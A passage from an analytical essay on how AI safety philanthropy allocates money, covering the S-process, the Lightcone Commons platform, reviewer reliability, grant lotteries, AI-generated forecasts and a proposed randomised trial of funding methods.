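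Rounds have repeatedly distributed more than the fund estimated. It expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks of 2026. Tallinn's share of the 2026 main round exceeded that range even without Moskovitz's. One likely reason is that funders see the best unfunded projects before they settle on a total. The fund also planned three smaller rounds for 2026 of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with recommendations due by the end of November.

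Not all of this money goes to AI safety. The fund does not break down its 2025 recommendations by cause, but sorting the 88 projects by what each organisation mainly does gives a rough answer:

| Group | Projects | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI safety, AI policy or the social effects of AI | 58 | $23.9m | 70% |
| Broader or hard to classify, such as Lightcone and the forecasting site Metaculus | 24 | $7.2m | 21% |
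| Biology, food security or longer lives | 6 | $3.2m | 9% |

AI's share was therefore between 70% and 91%. The largest awards went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development ($2.04 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million) and MIRI. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to help prevent its use in making dangerous viruses, received $1.5 million.

### Nine minutes per application

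The fund asked each of its twelve evaluators in 2026 for about 30 hours of work to consider more than 200 applications. An evaluator who divided that time equally would have had about nine minutes per application, with none left for discussion. The evaluators had $63.13 million to recommend, an average of $5.3 million each, or about $175,000 for each hour of work requested.

Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours on every round, sometimes several times as much, and still felt "starved for time". He already knew many of the applicants and took extensive notes, but he found it impossible to keep track of so many at once and wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down". The rules made this worse by requiring evaluators to look at every application several times. He thought better software had already helped during the round and could help a lot more.

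He also remarked that a person might direct more money in those 30 hours than they will earn in their life. This makes it hard to know when to stop, since another hour might always improve a large grant. He responds by continuing his writing, because funders trust him for his knowledge of the field.

Under this kind of pressure, evaluators rely on what they already know, as Optimism's voters did when they had 643 projects to judge. The S-process has better-informed evaluators and far fewer projects, but an unknown applicant with a difficult idea still needs somebody to spend several hours on it.

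Lobbying is another risk. Mowshowitz worries that rich people who start giving can no longer have normal friendships and conversations, because everyone will want something from them. Evaluators face a milder version of this, though he says it has not happened to him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and he plans to watch for it. Three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 stayed anonymous. Anonymity protects them from applicants but also stops outsiders from checking whether they have ties to the winners.

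Such ties are common, because people who know the field well usually work in it. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. The Main Track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.61 million, as one would expect if the two had stayed out of the decision. But the three Freedom evaluators who supplied nearly all the rest were still their colleagues in the same round. Mowshowitz founded a small policy group, Balsa Research, and *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes its appeal for $650,000 in donations. The 2025 list contains no award to Balsa.

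### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped write the S-process software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open the method to more donors. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wanted a platform that anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join without promising any money in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, in contrast, has run its rounds for at most a few funders, and in 2025 for Tallinn alone.

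Everyone on the platform enters a funding order, a ranking that also states how far to fund each entry before moving on. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives the example of a funder who supports one project until another dollar would do as much good at a second, then funds both until a third is just as good, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can include evaluators as well as projects in their orders. For instance, a donor who trusts one evaluator most can let that person direct the first $500,000, and divide the rest between two others.

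Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total and the project receives $150,000.

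The rule reduces the incentive to wait but does not remove it. The larger funder can still do what Dana did to Eli and leave the project out of its order, in which case the smaller one may pay the entire $150,000. The project loses nothing, and the larger funder has $75,000 more for its other favourites.

The platform relies on openness to discourage this. By default, all funders and evaluators can see the evaluators' orders. When a funder changes its budget or choices, the others may respond. The round ends only when everyone has approved their own grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka will permanently exclude any who do not. Lightcone Commons describes its cost-sharing rule as "good enough" rather than perfect.

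The rule is also fair only in a limited sense, because it is based on how much money a funder brings to the round, regardless of their total wealth. A billionaire who brings $1 million pays the same share as someone for whom $1 million is most of their savings.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with reductions for large sums. Lightcone keeps 3%, and 2% goes to the evaluators whose advice the funders followed. On $20 million of grants, Lightcone would receive $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The evaluators' share pays for work that busy people might otherwise refuse, but it rewards them for attracting donors' money, whether or not the grants turn out well.

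Lightcone Commons drops several rules that had strained the S-process. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field and need not attend meetings, and a project can be considered without a speculation grant. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator for the first round, planned to skip applications outside his main interests. This gives him more time for each application he reads, but no evaluator is required to read the rest.

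Matching pledges also no longer receive special credit. A commenter who had received such a pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund approved of the change, because much of the money that pledges attract would have arrived anyway. The commenter also said it would be odd if a grant Tallinn made through one organisation counted as the outside donation that released his money through another.

For projects that cannot wait, funders can give budgets to direct grantors, who work much like speculators. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to repay part of a grant that the round almost supported, and to give bigger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out to be excellent. If funders do this, unusual choices cost grantors less than they cost speculators.

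Nobody on the platform can veto somebody else's grant. Lightcone can refuse to send money through its own legal entities, but the funder can then pay the project directly. The lack of a veto suits donors with very different views, but it also means that a harmful project needs only one donor's support. As a safeguard, the other evaluators can read the proposal and argue against it before it is funded.

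### The first round

The launch announcement gave a tentative list of funders for the first round:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3m and $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

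The list adds up to at least $24.3 million, near the top of the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka expected. Tallinn's condition was in effect a matching pledge for the whole round, and the other funders on the list were enough to meet it. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which both work almost entirely on AI, could use the platform to share the cost of grants they were already considering. The platform also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund.

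Applications closed on 23 August, with recommendations due by about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them. The best guide to their size is an estimate in Manifund's bulletin that $45 million will go through the platform in 2026. The second round was not due to finish until January 2027, so nearly all of that money would have to come from the first round, which would make it about twice as large as Habryka had expected. But the estimate covers the whole year and may include money that funders have promised but not yet paid.

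One reader complained that quarterly rounds with a two-month review could leave applicants waiting up to five months. Habryka replied that the long gap applied only to the first round and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. That would be much faster than the Survival and Flourishing Fund but leave evaluators less time for each decision.

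Other funders have begun to use the platform for their own programmes. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a fund sponsored by Ought, a nonprofit that works on AI and reasoning. It also enters these applications in the general round.

### How decentralised is it?

Four donors were to supply at least $20 million (82%) of the $24.3 million on the launch list, including $10 million (41%) from Tallinn. Any donor could leave before the end, and without Tallinn's money the round would have been less than $15 million. The two smallest donors together had about 1% of the money, and so about 1% of the influence over where it went.

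The power to choose evaluators is also concentrated, because Habryka selects them unless a funder brings one. The seven confirmed at launch included Habryka, who also runs the platform and the organisation that collects its fee, and Caleb Parikh, who headed two of the participating funds. They also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president. Even if all seven are excellent judges, their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

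The platform also overlaps with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz pay for both, Mowshowitz and Soares have evaluated for both, and Lightcone Infrastructure helped to build both. The fund recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone in 2025. A group that either the platform or the fund turns down can apply to the other, but some of the same people will be involved.

Even so, the two systems have changed who decides how some very large fortunes are spent. Most of Moskovitz's AI money goes through Coefficient Giving, whose staff choose the grants. In 2026 he also put $29 million into a round evaluated by twelve outsiders and offered Lightcone Commons up to $10 million over its first year. Projects that Coefficient's staff dislike can now seek his funding another way.

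The balance between donors could change quickly. Mowshowitz's main reason for promoting Lightcone Commons was that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would soon have a lot of money to give away and little time to decide where. If ten new donors brought $10 million each, Tallinn's share would fall from 41% to 8%, though much of the new money might depend on one company's stock price.

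## How to tell whether a funding method chooses well

A regrantor, a panel of evaluators and a foundation can each point to good projects they have funded, but that does not show which of them chooses best. A fair test would give two methods the same budget and the same pool of applicants. Judges who did not know which method had chosen each project would rate the results on measures fixed in advance. The testers would also estimate which projects would have gone ahead without the grant. No published test of AI safety funding seems to have met all these conditions.

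### Why a list of successes misleads

Suppose Fund X publishes a list of six successes and Fund Y a list of three.

| | Fund X | Fund Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the list | 6 | 3 |
| Grants made | 100 | 20 |
| Successes per 100 grants | 6 | 15 |
| Successes if the fund had drawn the same number of applicants at random | 2 | 4 |
| Listed successes that would have happened without the grant | 5 | 1 |

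Method X made 100 grants and funded six successful projects. Method Y made only 20 grants and had fewer successes, but a higher success rate. X's success rate was three times what it would have achieved by choosing applicants at random, while Y's applicants were so strong that a random choice would have done better than Y did. However, five of X's six successful projects would have succeeded without its money, so X added one success with its 100 grants, while Y added two with its 20.

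The figure for a random draw is the hardest to find. A fund can follow up the applicants it rejected, but their record may understate what they could have done with its money. To find out, the fund would have to give grants to some of them.

Nobody knows how many successes Manifund's money would have produced among the projects its regrantors passed over, so the six successes in its appeal, out of 201 projects, can't by themselves show that the regrantors chose well. Manifund nevertheless argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Academic studies often leave out rejected applications too. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers only the 227 successful applications out of 2,063.

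### What the usual measures miss

Since nobody can yet see how a grant affected the outcome of advanced AI, funders rely on earlier signs of success.

The later funding a group raises is easy to count and hard to fake, since someone else has to provide the money. The claimed 53-fold return on Timaeus depends entirely on this measure. But it mostly reflects what other funders think, and a single funder supplies about half of all AI safety funding. An early grant can also lead to later ones by making a group look credible, whether or not its research is good. Groups whose work helps companies build more powerful models may find it easiest to raise more money.

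Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but those researchers may have cited it to refute it, or because it helped them make a model more capable. Confidential tests and most lobbying earn no citations, and neither does a researcher's decision to keep a dangerous idea private. Judged by citations, a fund that favoured crowded topics would also look better than one that backed neglected ones.

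Use of a project's work by AI companies or governments comes closer to what donors want, but outsiders see only part of it. FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, gives an example in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*: Transluce, a research group that builds tools for overseeing AI. Anthropic named one of these tools in the Claude 4 system card, which describes the new model's abilities and risks. FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in the system cards for flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since, although many labs already use the tools privately. Use can also be a bad sign. A company may adopt a safety tool because it helps engineers improve their models faster, and a government may adopt a harmful policy.

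Grantees' later careers are another common measure. Joseph Bloom, one of Manifund's examples, now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. But capable people often find good jobs without a grant, so a fund that picks the most employable applicants will look successful even if it changes nothing. Some people who train in safety research later work on making AI more powerful, and a simple count of people working at AI companies would include them.

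Experts who score finished work can account for harms, such as a paper advancing AI capabilities more than safety, and can judge work that nobody has cited. But they may overrate a project because they know its founders later became famous, or because they share the field's current opinions. Their scores are probably still the best available measure for AI safety, provided that enough experts take part and they rate possible harm separately.

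In *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several kinds of evidence, since no single measure can show that a funding mechanism changed how researchers behave. Combining measures helps most when they have different faults. Later funding, citations and expert scores all tend to favour already well-known groups, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

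### Crowds and experts in the theatre

*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2015) compared the theatre projects backed on the largest crowdfunding site with the choices of a panel of national experts. The crowd and the experts largely agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts would not. Those projects turned out as well as the ones both groups liked.

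The comparison could not show whether the crowd missed good projects, because projects the crowd rejected did not get its money. The comparison is therefore better evidence for adding a crowd to an expert panel than for replacing the panel.

A play is also easier to judge than safety research. Its backers are often its future audience and can see the result on opening night, while donors to interpretability research seldom use it themselves. The finding applies best to things that many donors use, such as an online forum or a shared office.

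### How far expert reviewers agree

Expert panels are the usual alternative to crowds, but scientific reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated that the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The rest of the variation came from other sources, such as who read the application.

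Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.25, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.5 and nine give 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders would have needed eight to 14 reviewers per application, but had an average of 3.5 to 4.7. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more, possibly because they noticed different strengths and flaws.

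Discussion can make agreement look better than it is. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

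- Individual reviewers scored 0.08 before discussion.
- Members of the same panel scored 0.67 after discussion.
- Different panels scored −0.05 after discussion.

The members of each panel reached agreement through discussion, but the panels still disagreed with each other. Evaluators in an S-process round also discuss projects before they settle their value curves, so their final agreement may be weak evidence of what another group would have chosen.

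Reviewers find weak proposals easier to recognise than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, says that review also picks out the very best proposals and is arbitrary mainly in the upper middle. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a large European programme.

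Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a literature review that described peer review as at best a weak predictor of later research performance. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reached a similar conclusion about one large funder. Such studies can compare only funded projects, most of which had scored well, so they do not show that reviewers fail to spot bad applications.

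Nobody has published a comparable reliability figure for AI safety grantmakers, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund could calculate one from its evaluators' curves. Grantmakers might agree more in a small field where people know each other, but some of that agreement would come from having heard the same opinions. If agreement is as low as in Norway, a regrantor who acts alone will often fund a project that another would reject, even when both are competent.

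### The same proposals under two methods

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has come closest to a fair comparison. In 2024 it put 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences through two selection processes. In one, staff cut the list by half and a panel of eight chose from what remained. In the other, the 323 applicants each reviewed four or five of one another's proposals. Each proposal received about ten reviews, and the foundation averaged the scores after dropping the highest and lowest.

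*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose 11, with only three in common. Two random draws of those sizes would share 0.8 proposals on average, so the two processes agreed more than they would by chance, but not much more.

Much of the difference may have been luck. Butters and colleagues simulated repeating the applicants' process by resampling its reviews 500 times. On average, only 5.5 of the ten winners won again, and no proposal won every time. A method that repeats only about half its own choices is unlikely to match another method on most of them. There is no comparable figure for the panel.

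The applicants' process took about six weeks instead of 13 or 14, but used 1,763 hours of people's time instead of 279. Butters and colleagues say they cannot yet judge which process chose better projects, because there were too few projects and too little time had passed. AI safety funders could copy the design, though applicants in a small field might mark down their rivals. A few applicants in the German trial did seem to give unusually low scores, and the trimming removed most of those scores.

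### What grant lotteries have shown

An earlier Volkswagen Foundation programme, for risky ideas in science and engineering, compared jury selection with a lottery. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes how it worked from 2017. Staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications per round, and a jury removed any that were scientifically unsound and picked its 15 to 20 favourites. The foundation then put all the sound applications, including the favourites, into a drum and drew as many as the jury had picked.

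About 60% of projects in both groups led to publications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, an initiative to improve how research is assessed, also reports that the groups had similar patent outcomes and effects on careers. Women led one in four of the funded projects, up from one in six before the lottery.

This does not show that juries are useless, because the jury had already removed the weak applications. The groups were also small, since the whole programme funded only 183 projects over eight rounds. With 80 projects in each group, a standard test would miss a real difference between publication rates of 60% and 75% almost half the time. Counting publications may also hide the results that matter most. If one project in 100 produced a breakthrough, the two groups could have equal publication rates but very different value.

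New Zealand's Health Research Council used a lottery to choose among vetted applicants, so researchers could directly estimate the effect of a grant by comparing winners with losers. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years and could not tell whether the money had affected their output. AI safety funders use few measures that can estimate this effect.

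Lotteries also affect who applies. After the British Academy introduced one for small grants, applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round. A fund that compared its results before and after changing its method would therefore be comparing different groups of applicants.

A lottery can also serve as a baseline for judging AI safety funding. If a panel cannot choose better than a random draw from sound applications, its extra hours are hard to justify. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that holding a lottery before review cut a German scheme's total cost of allocating grants by 68%. But an AI safety fund would need to screen out dangerous projects before drawing names.

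### Forecasts and rankings by AI

AI tools have made it much cheaper to assess a long list of projects. In mid-2026, FutureSearch used its forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals, each at three funding levels. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. For each proposal, the forecaster estimated the chance that a named outsider would take a public action that required significant resources, based on the applicants' new work, by the end of 2028.

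The forecasts compare what would happen with and without a particular gift, allowing for other donors who might step in. FutureSearch's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that donors give to projects they think will succeed, so a donation is evidence that a project is good even if the money makes no difference. A forecaster who skipped the comparison would count that evidence as an effect of the gift.

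The table shows five of the forecasts, with the gain per $100,000 added.

| Group and outcome | Gift | Chance without gift | Chance with gift | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians sign its statements | $1m | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| Transluce: two labs or government institutes report using its tools | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |
| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
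| Timaeus: two outside groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |

ControlAI gains the most in total and AI Safety Camp the most per dollar, but the outcomes differ in value and difficulty. The choice of threshold also matters, because ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying signatures and a target of 130 would have made the gift look almost pointless. FutureSearch warns that the ranking does not show which groups most deserve money, and that its forecasts may underweight red flags. An outcome can also count as a success even if it speeds up dangerous AI.

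Some of the research behind the forecasts was useful. It showed that Timaeus no longer needed the money after joining Resolution, which helps explain the small gain. But when FutureSearch gave three of the same questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the answers sometimes differed widely. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how companies train AI, Claude put the chance of success without a gift at 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. Claude found relevant facts that FutureSearch missed, including the lab director's seat on an EU advisory panel. But on ControlAI, Claude accepted the group's own count of its supporters.

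Nobody can check these forecasts until the outcomes are known. FutureSearch says its tool has beaten other AI agents on thousands of different questions, which is encouraging but does not test its estimates of what donations achieve. Even in 2029, each project will have had only one level of funding, so nobody will know what would have happened at the others. If the forecasts are right, about six of the 18 projects would succeed without the gifts, and between eight and nine with all of them, at a cost of $15.8 million. Chance alone could easily change either number by two.

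Manifund thought Claude did a "pretty good" job of ranking its past regrants, but the people who checked the ranking already knew which groups had done well. Claude's training data may also have included this information, and a language model may rank projects by how often they appear in its training data. A better test would give only the original applications to a model that has no information about later events, and compare its ranking with blind expert scores.

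Manifund's plan to value grantmaking funds in play money is not yet far enough along to validate. The funder bulletin that Manifund calls an early step does not show whose grants achieved more. Valuing a fund means valuing its grants, and many projects have several funders who would each like the credit. Manifund compares the plan to the early work of GiveWell, which mainly evaluates global health charities. But GiveWell could use randomised trials of measures such as mosquito nets, and AI safety has no comparable evidence. Because the valuations are in play money, nobody loses real money if the estimates are wrong.

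### A trial that could start with one call for applications

An AI safety funder could test two methods on grants of about $25,000. Suppose 300 applications pass a check for eligibility and serious danger. After applications close, the organisers pair similar projects and toss a coin for each pair. One application goes to regrantors who can each act alone, and the other to a panel that averages its members' scores. Applicants do not know in advance which method they will face, so the methods cannot attract different people. The trial then has four steps:

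1. The organisers publish the measures they will use and how they will compare the results.
2. Each method chooses 20 of its 150 applications to fund outright and names 20 more that it would like to fund. A lottery gives grants to ten of those 20. Each method therefore makes 30 grants, for $750,000.
3. Two years later, the organisers pay every applicant, funded or not, to write a two-page report on what they have done since. The reports leave out names and sources of money.
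4. Nine specialists who took no part in the choices score each report, once for its value to safety and once for possible harm, including any contribution to more powerful AI.

Comparing the two sets of 30 grants shows which method's projects the specialists rate more highly. Comparing lottery winners with losers shows how much difference the grants made, including whether the losers found money elsewhere. That estimate applies best to borderline projects, since other funders may be more willing to support the top 20.

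At 20 minutes per report, the specialists would need 900 hours, which would cost $90,000 at $100 an hour. That is 6% of the $1.5 million in grants, most of which the funder would have given away anyway. The specialists may recognise some projects, so the organisers should also ask them to guess which method handled each application. If they guess no better than chance, the test was effectively blind.

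One round could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations in the specialists' scores. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 90% chance of detecting half that difference requires 132 funded projects per method. Five rounds would provide 150, for $7.5 million in grants, less than 1% of Coefficient Giving's planned commitments for 2026. Those rounds would need 1,500 applications, which several funders could attract if they cooperated, since the Alignment Project drew more than 800 in its first round.

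In a medical example, Stafford and colleagues estimate that a trial would take about 17 years, because it would wait to see how many patients benefit. Scoring AI safety work after two years is much faster but relies on the specialists' opinion of its eventual value. An AI safety trial would also leave out regrants to people who never apply.

The organisers could also use the lottery to test AI forecasts. Before the draw, a forecaster could predict each borderline project's score with and without a grant. The organisers could then compare the predicted gain with the actual difference in scores between winners and losers.
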